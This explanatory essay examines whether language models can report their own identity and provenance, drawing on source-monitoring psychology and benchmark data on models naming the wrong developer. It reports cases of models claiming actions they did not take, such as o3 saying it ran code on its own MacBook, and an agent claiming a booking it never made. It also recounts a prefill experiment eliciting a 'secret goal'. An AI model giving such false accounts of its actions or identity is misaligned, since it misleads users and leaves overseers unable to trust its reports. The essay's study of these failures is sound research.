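# Can language models reliably report their own identity, version and provenance?

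## What a model has to go on when it describes itself

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People sometimes ask these models which company built them, whether they wrote an essay a student handed in, where they found a statistic, or whether they really ran the tests on a piece of code. A self-report is a statement a model makes about itself, its outputs, its inner workings or its actions. Many self-reports concern provenance, which means where a text, a fact, an idea or the model itself came from.

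Chatbots' answers about their own identity, version and provenance are often wrong, even though they read as fluently as anything else a chatbot writes. Whether an answer is likely to be right depends mostly on what information the model has available when it answers.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into word-sized pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software builds the answer one token at a time by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the function again. Training sets the numbers inside the function, which are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. In ordinary use, conversations don't change the weights.

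Anything that differs between conversations must therefore come in through the context, the text a model can read while it answers. The context holds instructions, any documents the user has attached, the results of any tools, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, which it reads as text like the rest. If a model describes itself correctly other than by luck, the information came from the weights, the context, or the computation that combines them.

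Training has two main phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* likens the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". This base model does not yet behave like an assistant. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that it may continue a question with more questions, because questions in its training text often follow one another. To get answers, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model fill in the Assistant's turn. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an early version of this method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. They describe the Assistant as something like a character in a story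 that the model writes.

The second phase, post-training, gives the model its assistant character and habits. Developers first train it on curated dialogues, then adjust it toward answers preferred by human raters or by a program that imitates them. Chatbots learn much of how they talk about themselves in this phase. Šekrst searched four collections of training text for the phrase "as an AI language model". It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which predates the spread of chatbots. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection, and 2,664 times per billion in a set of curated dialogues. Šekrst also tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of its outputs. Further training on 0.65 billion tokens of curated dialogue raised that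 to 31.1%.

The habit depended on formatting. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the finished model's rate fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. The models in the study have at most 1.4 billion weights, tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems. But whatever the model's size, raters who choose between two answers see only text. They can check whether a model gave the right company name, but they can't check statements about what goes on inside the model.

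A model's third source of information about itself is the system prompt, the instructions that the company running a product places before the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, includes the line "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5", followed by a list of the company's other models. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that these texts also supply facts such as the current date, and that updates to them do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model. The same model can therefore be given its name in the app but not elsewhere.

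Many models now also work as agents, using tools to work through a task. An agent acts by writing a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that requests, for example, a web search or a command on a computer. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the context, and the model continues from there. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is called the transcript, or the "trace" in OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows*. In its guidance for people who test agents, Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome with the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent's statement that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

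### The questions and the evidence

Most questions people ask a model about itself are of five kinds: who made it and which model it is, whether it wrote a given text, where a fact came from, why it answered as it did, and what it did. Psychologists study the human counterpart of several of these as source monitoring, the process by which people judge where a memory, belief or idea came from. A model has four possible sources of evidence for its answers, and they differ widely in quality.

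The context is the best source when it contains the fact in question. It can also mislead, because other people write most of it. A developer can even put words in the model's own turn as if the model had written them, which is called prefill.

A model can also draw on what training taught it about itself. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, argue that a model has no inherent grasp of which system it is and needs training to tell itself apart from others. Developers supply some of that training on purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and values the company intends for its models. Training on plain statements can be enough to change behaviour. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of "The AI Assistant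 Pangolin responds in German." When they then instructed it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so. This is encouraging if the statements are true, but a false one would presumably have worked as well.

A language model doesn't remember being trained. Each training example changes the weights slightly, and these changes add up to abilities without leaving a dated record of what caused them. A model can describe its training only where someone wrote a description and put it in the training text or the context. *LLMs don’t know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reaches a similar view from quick tests of current Claude and OpenAI models. It reports that after millions of practice episodes on very hard tasks, the models "seem to have no memory" of what those episodes could have taught them about themselves. Without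 a system prompt, they gave the right model family, such as Claude, but could not reliably identify themselves more specifically.

A model also draws on what its training text contains about other speakers, including people. Most writing about a model appears after its release, so its pretraining data describes its predecessors and rivals far better than the model itself. Marks and colleagues cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining sugar cravings, and OpenAI's o3, which sometimes reported running code on its own external MacBook Pro. The same mechanism plausibly explains many cases in which a model gives the wrong name for itself.

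The last source is internal activity, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to each token. This might give a model privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs would lack. Models seem able to use some of this information. A preliminary report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know ...?*, replicates earlier findings that recent models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and act on it. The evidence for any deeper access is weaker. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviews a year of experiments in which researchers insert the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and ask whether the model detects it. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, though only their makers can examine in this way the models most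 likely to have a real ability.

The table sets out what each source could contribute to each question.

| Question | Context | Training about itself | Training text about others | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made you, and which model are you? | A name in the system prompt | Usually the developer and family | Names of other well-known chatbots | No obvious trace of a product name |
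| Did you write this text? | The earlier reply, if it is still there | A description of its usual style | Common ideas of how AI prose looks | Perhaps how probable the text is under its own weights |
| Where did this fact come from? | A document or search result that contains the fact | Little, since training keeps no log of sources | Works that people usually cite for such a fact | Perhaps how firmly the weights hold the fact |
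| Why did you answer that way? | Any reasoning the model wrote out first | General accounts of its habits and values | Reasons that people usually give | The computation itself, if the model can read it |
| What did you do? | The transcript, as far as it is still there | General accounts of how it works on tasks | Reports that workers usually write | Little once the step is over |

The source in the fourth column, training text in which people answer similar questions, is always available. A model can therefore give a plausible reply even when the other three sources contain nothing relevant, so a fluent answer is poor evidence that the model had any information about itself.

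### When a report counts as reliable

A correct answer can be luck, so reliability needs a stricter definition than being right. Three tests do most of the work.

A model's reports about its identity are reliable only if they are accurate more often than a constant guess of the most common true answer. That baseline can be very high. If a website sends nine in ten of its conversations to one model and the rest to another, a program that always prints the first model's name is right 90% of the time without any information about which model is answering.

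A reliable model's confidence also matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A model that is always certain but right only 60% of the time does not meet this standard, even if 60% is well above chance. To show how confident models were, Variengien let them give several guesses at their own name, each with a probability.

A model's report about itself is informative only if it would have been different had the truth been different. Šekrst asks whether the report would have changed if the state had been different and the prompt the same. A tape recording of someone saying that it is raining fails this test. The sentence may be true today, but the tape would play the same words in sunshine, so a listener learns nothing about the weather.

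Researchers can approach this last test in two ways. The first is to hold the model fixed and vary the wording of the question. The finished OLMo 2 model denied being conscious in 58.8% of cases when asked directly, and in 92.0% when the prompt had already asserted that it has no inner life. The change in wording alone raised the rate by 33 points. The second is to compare models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) scores each model's predictions about its own behaviour against the behaviour of every other model. If the predictions reflect self-knowledge, they should fit the model that made them better than they fit the others. Even on the evaluation where self-reports did best, they fitted other models about as well.

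A name copied from a system prompt can pass some of the tests and fail another. If someone selects Opus 5 in Claude's app and asks which model is answering, the model can answer correctly by repeating the name in its prompt. Across many users with different models selected, such answers are far more accurate than any constant guess. But if an engineer swapped in a different model's weights and left the prompt alone, the reply would most likely still be "Opus 5", because the prompt would still contain that name.

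Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran the reverse of this swap, keeping the weights and changing the name. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a list of words such as "me", "mine", "they" and "theirs", and had it write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. When one line in the system prompt gave its true identity, GPT-4o's answers tied "GPT" to the self-words on 98% of items. When the line instead identified it as Gemini, a Google model, this fell to 6%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted less in the matching comparison, from 81% to 44%. These are old models, and word association is only an indirect measure of how a model would answer a plain question.

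A model that copies its name from the prompt can still identify itself fairly reliably if the company updates the prompt whenever it changes the model. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic warns that users can switch models mid-conversation, so an earlier message that gives another name may have been accurate. It adds that a user may have selected one of the Claude Fable models and had the query redirected to Opus 5 by a safety mechanism, which seems inconsistent with the prompt's line about the "currently selected" version. According to the same prompt, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. For those two, the answer to "which model are you?" depends on whether the user means the weights or the product.

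### Error, invention, role-play and lying

It is usually premature to call a model's false self-report a lie. A lie is ordinarily a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Showing that a model lied therefore requires evidence that it had the truth available and that the false answer served to deceive.

Explaining a wrong name as a simple error takes far fewer assumptions than explaining it as concealment. *Some models don't identify with their official name* gives examples from the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In that reasoning, two Chinese models used the wrong name: DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale referred to itself as ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 wrote a plan to explain that it was Claude. A model hiding its real name might still use it in its reasoning, so a wrong name in both the reasoning and the answer suggests a mistake. This evidence is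 not conclusive, because written reasoning is itself output and may leave out much of the computation.

Invention differs slightly in that the model fills a gap with detail that has no basis, with no sign of intent to deceive. Examples include o3's MacBook and the Claude model that ran a vending business and told a customer it was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie".

In instructed role-play, a model says something false about itself because someone asked it to. A bank, for example, may want its chatbot to use a name the bank has chosen, whatever model runs underneath. Anthropic calls statements made while playing a character or arguing an assigned side "performative assertions", and *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* treats them as an exception to the usual duty of honesty. A customer who believes what the bank's chatbot says can still be misled.

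These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. Lehr and colleagues tried to rule out role-play by adding instructions to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference for its assigned identity did not change. They read this as evidence against role-play, but it seems weaker evidence than they suggest, because a model told to be unbiased still has its assigned name and could go on playing the part. Marks and colleagues prefilled Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about taking care not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model finished it with "making paperclips". The experimenters had written the incriminating half of this apparent confession, and paperclips are a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training gave the model any such goal.

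Researchers can make most measurements of self-report without knowing which of these things happened. They can count wrong names by comparing the name the model gave with the name of the model that was running, and they can usually count false claims about finished work by comparing the agent's closing message with its transcript. The cause matters more when someone wants to fix the problem. A line in the system prompt can supply a missing name, but it would do little about a model that had the right name and withheld it.

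## How people misattribute the origins of their memories

People are also often wrong about where their knowledge came from, usually without lying. Someone might tell a joke to the friend they heard it from, or recommend a restaurant to the colleague who told them about it. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for about half a century. Their experiments, unlike most anecdotes about chatbots, have an experimenter who knows the true source of every item.

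### Memories without labels

By the 1970s, experiments had shown that people add details to their memories. In the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell describe an experiment in which people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher, and many later remembered hearing that he broke it. The psychologist Marcia Johnson recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that this view of memory seemed incomplete. If people build their memories partly from guesses, something must keep them from believing everything they imagine.

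Johnson and Carol Raye used the term "reality monitoring" for the process of distinguishing what one perceived from what one produced or imagined. In *Reality Monitoring* (1981), they proposed that memories of real events contain, on average, more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental effort that went into them, such as deliberately building up an image.

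Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) extended the idea to all kinds of sources, including which of two people said something. The central claim of their source monitoring framework is that a memory carries no label of its source, so people infer the source from the features that come to mind. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sounds of a news story but no pictures probably heard it on the radio.

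People also infer where a memory came from by what seems plausible. Someone who has forgotten where they read a political claim may attribute it to a left-wing newspaper because it sounds like something that paper would print. As *Source memory for advertisements* points out, this inference requires no memory of the event. It is correct as long as the actual source is the one the person would expect.

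Most of these judgements are quick. Johnson, Kounios and Reeder, in *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, found that people recognise an item before they can identify its source. Sometimes a slower check follows, as when a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people are more likely to make this check when a mistake would have serious consequences.

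People misattribute memories because memories from different sources can have similar features. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so judging by vividness works on average but sometimes fails. Mistakes are more common when the sources are similar and when people are distracted or have to answer quickly.

On this account, right and wrong attributions come from the same process. This fits a brain imaging study described in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017), in which people made source errors when their brains had reactivated material from the wrong source. On average, people rate false memories as somewhat less rich in sensory detail than true ones, but that difference can't show whether a particular memory is true.

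### Claiming other people's ideas

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy (1989) studied unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in the laboratory. People in groups of four took turns naming members of a category. According to Government Executive's *The Biggest Reason We Steal Other People’s Ideas* (2015), the categories were sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, and each person gave four items per category. Participants then tried to write down only their own items, and then to add new ones that nobody had mentioned. According to a summary quoted by The Marginalian (2014), 75% of them listed at least one plagiarised item as their own, and 70% offered at least one as new. Nearly all the plagiarised items had come from other people.

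Those figures count people who made at least one error, which makes the errors look more frequent than they were. In the new-item task, 9% of answers were plagiarised, according to *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, a student paper (Elliman, 2009). Each person gave sixteen answers. If every answer had an independent 9% chance of being plagiarised, about 78% of people would plagiarise at least once. The same arithmetic applies to any figure for chatbots that counts conversations with at least one error.

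Many later studies replicated the effect, but researchers dispute what it shows. Brown and Murphy required people to list as many items as they had originally contributed. Participants who couldn't remember enough had to guess, and some may have knowingly listed other people's items. The design also asked people only for their own ideas, so it could detect when they claimed someone else's idea but not when they credited their own idea to someone else.

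Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, let people stop listing items whenever they liked, and asked some of them to list their partner's items instead of their own. In one experiment, 40 people worked in pairs on eight categories, such as fruit and kitchen utensils, and came back a day and a week later. People listed their own items as their partner's about twice as often as they listed their partner's items as their own.

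Part of the reason is that people remember their own ideas better, so they have more of them to put on the wrong list. In a follow-up, 19 participants sorted everything they remembered into two columns. After a day they misplaced 6.3% of their own ideas and 9.4% of their partner's. After a week the figures were 17.2% and 22.1%. The effect of delay was statistically reliable, but the difference between own and partner's ideas was not. Whether people seem more likely to claim others' ideas, to credit others with their own, or to do both equally therefore depends on the task and on the denominator used to calculate the error rate.

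When people can't remember who came up with an idea, they tend to guess that it was someone else. This is a sensible guess in a group of four, where three quarters of the ideas did come from someone else. Hollins and colleagues cite experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) with groups of different sizes. Participants who had produced a larger share of the ideas claimed more of other people's ideas and credited fewer of their own to others.

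The rate also depends on the task. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) had people take turns with a "computer partner" finding words in puzzles, and found substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had. In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, errors varied with perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people tried to remember.

An experiment by Stark and Perfect (2007), which Elliman recounts, tests the framework more sharply. After hearing a set of ideas, participants improved some of them, formed mental images of others, and encountered others again. They later plagiarised 8.8% of the ideas they had improved, 3.3% of those they had imagined and 3.1% of those they had only encountered again. Imagining an idea should also strengthen the memory of it, yet it made almost no difference, which counts against a rival theory that people claim whatever feels strongest in memory. The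 framework predicts that people will confuse improving an idea with inventing it, because the two involve similar mental work. A 2013 review, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, also describes source monitoring as the most plausible explanation.

People plagiarize unintentionally even when they are motivated to avoid it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) offered people money for avoiding plagiarism, but errors fell only slightly and nobody earned the reward. Marsh and colleagues had more success reducing plagiarism by telling people to consider carefully where each new idea had come from. They also found that a time limit increased it.

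### Suggested details and imagined actions

Source errors also matter in court. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed people slides of a car accident and then asked a question that mentioned a road sign. Of those asked about the sign they had seen, 75% later picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those asked about a different sign. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

Lindsay and Johnson (1989) suspected that part of the misinformation effect came from the way researchers tested memory. Their participants saw a picture and then read a text that mentioned things the picture didn't contain. One group answered yes or no to whether each item had been in the picture, and often said yes to items they had only read about. The other group had to say whether each item came from the picture, the text, both or neither, and showed no misinformation effect. The yes-or-no group seems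 to have treated familiarity as enough for a yes, without having to consider where it came from as the other group did.

It is unclear how widely this remedy works. In a master's thesis, *And That's the Way It Was?*, Nuest (1993) points out that Lindsay and Johnson presented the misleading text immediately after the event, whereas real witnesses may testify years later. Zaragoza and Lane (1994) found that people still misattributed suggested details to the event even when the test asked directly about source. A well-worded question only helps people use the information they still have.

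Researchers also dispute whether misinformation damages the original memory at all. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) argued that some people never noticed the original detail, and that others go along with an experimenter who seems to know better. Their test left out the suggested item and asked people to choose between the original item and a new one. Misled participants did about as well as everyone else, which suggests that much of the original memory had survived.

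People can also mislead themselves by imagining actions. Goff and Roediger, in *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998), read out simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". Participants only listened to some of these, imagined carrying out others, and performed the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined various actions one, three or five times. At the final test, they had to say what had happened in the first session only. The more often people had imagined an action, the more often they falsely remembered performing it, even if it had not come up in the first session.

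The effect also occurs outside the laboratory and with bizarre actions. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, people walked around a campus and either performed or imagined familiar and bizarre actions. Two weeks later, some falsely remembered performing actions of both kinds that they had imagined only once. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* reports that people can also misremember actions they observed as their own, and vice versa.

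### Reasons people give for their choices

Explaining a choice raises a harder problem, because people may never have had access to its cause, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 12% of shoppers chose the leftmost and 40% chose the rightmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

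Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with shared theories about what usually causes such behaviour. They compared participants' explanations with the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation, and the two often matched. If an outsider can produce the same explanation, the participant probably didn't need inside information to give it. People may still be right when the shared theory happens to be correct.

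Smith and Miller (1978) objected that many of the experiments showed an influence only by comparing groups, so a participant who saw one condition could not know what people in the other did. Newell and Shanks (2014) argued that position was probably not the immediate cause in the stocking study. Shoppers who worked from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse would end up with the pair on the right, yet they could truthfully deny choosing by position. These objections weaken the claim that people have no insight into their reasons. They do less to weaken the comparison with outsiders, which is also the easiest part to adapt to language models.

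Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions voiced afterwards. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers found few differences between explanations given after a swap and those for real choices.

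They called the effect choice blindness. In a later study, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas in a supermarket, and shoppers detected no more than about a third of the swaps. Some participants may have noticed a swap but politely said nothing, and the options in both studies were fairly similar. Still, a photograph in someone's hand looks like solid evidence of what they chose, and many people evidently trust it over their memory.

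### Measuring source judgements

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of whether someone can tell two sources apart. Suppose a test mixes sentences a person wrote with sentences someone else wrote, and the person labels each one "mine" or "not mine". The hit rate is the share of the person's own sentences that they label "mine", and the false alarm rate is the share of the other writer's sentences that they label "mine".

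Signal detection theory combines these two rates into a measure of sensitivity, the ability to tell the sources apart, and a measure of bias, the tendency to favour one answer whatever the truth:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some feeling of "mineness", and that the feelings for the two kinds of sentence form overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their peaks. At zero, the person can't tell the sources apart. Bias, c, shows where the person sets the threshold between the two answers. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means the person leans towards "mine".

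Three imaginary people show the difference. Each judges equal numbers of their own and someone else's sentences.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced judge | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.99 | 0 |
| Eager claimer | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Guesser | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | −1.28 |

The eager claimer is less accurate than the balanced judge but just as able to tell the sentences apart. They differ in how readily they claim a sentence as their own, which a clearer instruction might change. The guesser recognises 90% of their own sentences, but this is less impressive given their false alarms. The formulas don't work for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers usually adjust those rates slightly first.

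Many source tests allow a third answer, "new", for items that came from neither source. Batchelder and Riefer (1990) developed multinomial models for such tests. These models treat each answer as the end of a branching path. A person who recognises an item either remembers its source or guesses it. Someone who doesn't recognise the item may still guess that it is old, and then has to guess its source as well. Researchers estimate the probability of each branch from how often people give each answer to each kind of item.

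Guessing alone can make people seem to remember one source better than the other. A person might recognise 80% of the items from each source, remember the source of half of those, and judge one in five unrecognised items to be old. If this person guesses "partner" 70% of the time when unsure, the model predicts that they will correctly label about 71% of their partner's items but only 53% of their own, although they remember both equally well.

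New items have no source to remember, so when people mistake them for old ones, the sources they assign reveal their guessing habits. The basic model still has more unknowns than such data can determine, so researchers have to assume that some of the probabilities are equal. It also treats memory as all-or-nothing, whereas signal detection theory treats it as a matter of degree. Psychologists still argue over which is closer to the truth.

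Neither measure captures confidence. Sanders, Cowell and colleagues write in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance* that people are often highly confident about the wrong source, especially when they remember the item itself well. Strengthening memory for an item can therefore make confident errors about its source more common. By contrast, Mitchell and MacPherson cite patients with parietal lobe damage who identified sources as accurately as other people but felt less sure of their answers.

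### Rules for testing models

These experiments suggest five rules for anyone testing a language model's reports about sources.

1. Include items from neither source. If a model claims texts that neither it nor the named alternative wrote, its correct claims may be guesses too.
2. Separate recall from attribution. A model that fails to mention a document may not have retrieved it, or may have retrieved it and credited something else. Supplying the item and asking only about its source removes the first possibility.
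3. Report sensitivity and bias separately, along with the share of items from each source. Otherwise a habit of answering "I wrote that" can pass for self-recognition.
4. Score confidence apart from accuracy. A model may be sure that it has met a fact before and carry that certainty over to a source it has guessed.
5. Vary delay and load. A correct answer straight after a single item says little about a question asked after forty items and several pages of other text.

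Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, already score sensitivity, bias and confidence separately in models.

The wording of the question also matters. Lindsay and Johnson's results suggest that "Was this in the document?" and "Was this in the document, in the user's message, in both or in neither?" are different tests. Items that came from two places need particular care. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* found that an earlier memory test helped people tell sources apart when each item had a single source, but increased confusion when some items had appeared in several.

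### Where the analogy with models holds

The knowledge stored in a model's weights resembles human memories that carry no record of their source. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* argues that people don't tag most of their beliefs with a source, and instead work out the source later. Someone who expects rain after watching a forecast may not know whether the belief came from the map, the presenter's words or their own inference. Similarly, a model that states the date of a battle may not know where it got the date, but it can still offer a plausible source when asked, much as people do.

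A person who has forgotten where they learned something often remembers details of the occasion, such as the room or the speaker's voice, and can use those details to work out the source. But there is no good evidence that a language model's weights keep comparable details about when it learned a fact.

A model's context has no close human counterpart. It is a verbatim record in which markers usually show who wrote each part. A person who wants to know who proposed an idea at yesterday's meeting has to infer it from fragments, whereas a model with the full conversation in its context can look it up, so its correct answer may show only that it can read. The record also doesn't fade, so a week's delay doesn't itself change the task, but adding text between the item and the question does, as does software that shortens or removes the earlier part of the conversation.

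Models also lack one of the main cues that people use, the traces of effort that writing a sentence leaves and reading it doesn't. A model reads its own earlier replies like any other text, so its internal activity is the same whether it wrote them or someone else pasted them into its turn. One remaining clue is how probable the text is under the model's weights, but another writer's sentence may be just as probable.

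Prefill resembles the swapped photograph in the choice blindness experiments. In both cases, someone alters the evidence of an earlier act and then asks for an explanation. Johansson and Hall's participants had made a real choice, and some remembered it well enough to object, but a model that reads a prefilled answer has no earlier choice to remember.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a researcher can restart a model thousands of times from exactly the same context and change a single word. The researcher also knows the true source of every item in the context. Facts in the weights are harder to trace, because developers rarely publish their training data and a common fact may appear in thousands of documents. Psychologists avoid this problem by teaching participants new material and controlling its sources. Researchers can do the same with models by training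 them on invented facts.

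## Naming the developer and the model family

A model's developer is one of the easiest parts of a self-report to check, because the correct answer is usually public. Users have caught chatbots naming the wrong developer since at least 2023, and Li and colleagues collected some early cases. Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and sent a user who asked about its API to an OpenAI page. Some people suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and blamed overlapping training data. Google's Bard told a user in Chinese that Baidu had developed it, and gave the same answer when the user switched to English.

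### How often models get it wrong

Li and colleagues then tested 27 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They asked each one up to 77 questions, stopping as soon as another language model judged an answer to be confused. They asked models from English-speaking countries questions in Chinese, and vice versa. Seven of the 27 models (25.93%) failed.

The paper distinguishes six types of confusion. A model can give itself the wrong name, refer users to another company's links, claim abilities it lacks, describe its own profile wrongly, claim a tie to an unrelated organisation, or name the wrong creator. Wrong creators made up 63.13% of the confusions. Wrong names and wrong links, which earlier reports had publicised most, had almost disappeared, and Spark now gave the same correct introduction to every identity question. The headline figure is rough because the sample includes three versions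 of GPT-2, a 2019 model that predates ChatGPT, and because the paper counts two failing proprietary models in one place and three in another.

In 2026 a researcher used Claude to send 32 short prompts, such as "What is your name?" and "hi", to 102 models in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. A program searched the answers, and any reasoning the models wrote first, for claims to be another model. According to the results section of the write-up, 38 models made such a claim at least once, but the number in the introduction is 36. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its responses, Kimi K2.5 in 39% and the original DeepSeek V3 in 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several models from Alibaba's Qwen family claimed to be another model only in Chinese.

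Counting models with at least one error makes errors look more common than they are, as it did in Brown and Murphy's plagiarism experiment. The researcher made 56 calls to each model, so a model that erred independently on 1% of calls would have a 43% chance of being counted. In a later sweep of 190 models in eight languages, about 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but about 8% of all answers were wrong, and the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers.

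*Data Explorer*, from ZenMux, a company that routes requests to other companies' models, covers 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages as of November 2026. The models named the right developer in 84.5% of answers, named a different one in 8.2%, and refused or gave no usable name in the rest. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro named the right developer every time.

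Newer models are not always better at naming their developer. DeepSeek V4 Flash identified its developer in 96.6% of answers, but its successor, V4.1 Flash, did so in only 8.4% and named OpenAI in 77.1%. LongCat 2.5 Preview, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, was right in 9.8% of answers and named Anthropic in 41.2%. A perfect score can also be misleading, because a service that offers a model may add a hidden system prompt containing the model's name. The researcher behind the 102-model sweep excluded 25 other models for that reason.

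Models that reason before they answer may name their family more reliably. Lehr and colleagues questioned four such models from 2025 through their APIs, and the models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials. None gave its exact model name, but the errors were in the tier and version rather than the maker. The older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason first, were easier to lead into misidentifying themselves. Both were more easily led to identify themselves as Claude than as each other.

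A model that correctly answers a plain question about its identity may still give a false answer when pressed. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) used language models to interview 16 models, starting from 12 indirect prompts. One agent asked the question, a second decided whether to press for a clearer answer, up to three times, and a third judged the conversation. Each prompt started ten conversations, which gave 120 per model, or 90 for models that can't read images. The strict failure rate, which counts only direct claims to a false identity, ranged from 0% to 82% across models. The lenient rate, which also counts hedged and role-played claims, reached 96%.

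Those rates measure resistance to deliberate probing, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a wrong name. Krishna and Jain also found that their automated judge did not consistently distinguish direct claims from hedged ones. But the differences between versions are large enough that they would remain even if the judge misclassified some answers. The strict rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

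### Where the wrong names come from

Before post-training, a model can draw only on the names in its training text, and some are far more common than others. The study *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that the pretraining text of OLMo 3, an open model, contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. When the researchers asked the 32-billion-parameter base model about its identity, 25.6% of its answers identified it as GPT, 4.0% as Claude, 4.0% as DeepSeek and 2.3% as Gemini.

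The researchers then trained it on 1,000 human-written answers to everyday questions, having removed any that mentioned AI models or companies. The share of GPT claims still rose to 45.5%. This training apparently made the model act more like an assistant, and the assistant its training text mentioned most was ChatGPT.

The language of a question affects which name a model gives, because the model predicts each token from everything in the context. Chinese text about chatbots presumably mentions DeepSeek and Qwen more often than English text does, so those names become more likely in a Chinese conversation. In the 102-model sweep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT after one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek after another. In ZenMux's data, the same model made no errors in Chinese and did worst in French, and its most common wrong answer was the French company Mistral. The difference between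 the two tests suggests that wording also matters.

ZenMux found the highest accuracy in simplified Chinese, at 90.7%, and the lowest in Korean, at 80.7%. The effect described above would make accuracy in Chinese low, so it can't be the only one. Many of the models come from Chinese companies, which probably did most of their identity training in Chinese. The table shows how often some of the less consistent models named their own developer.

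| Model and developer | English | Simplified Chinese | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 100% | 67.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 80.0% | 94.5% | 54.5% | 29.1% |
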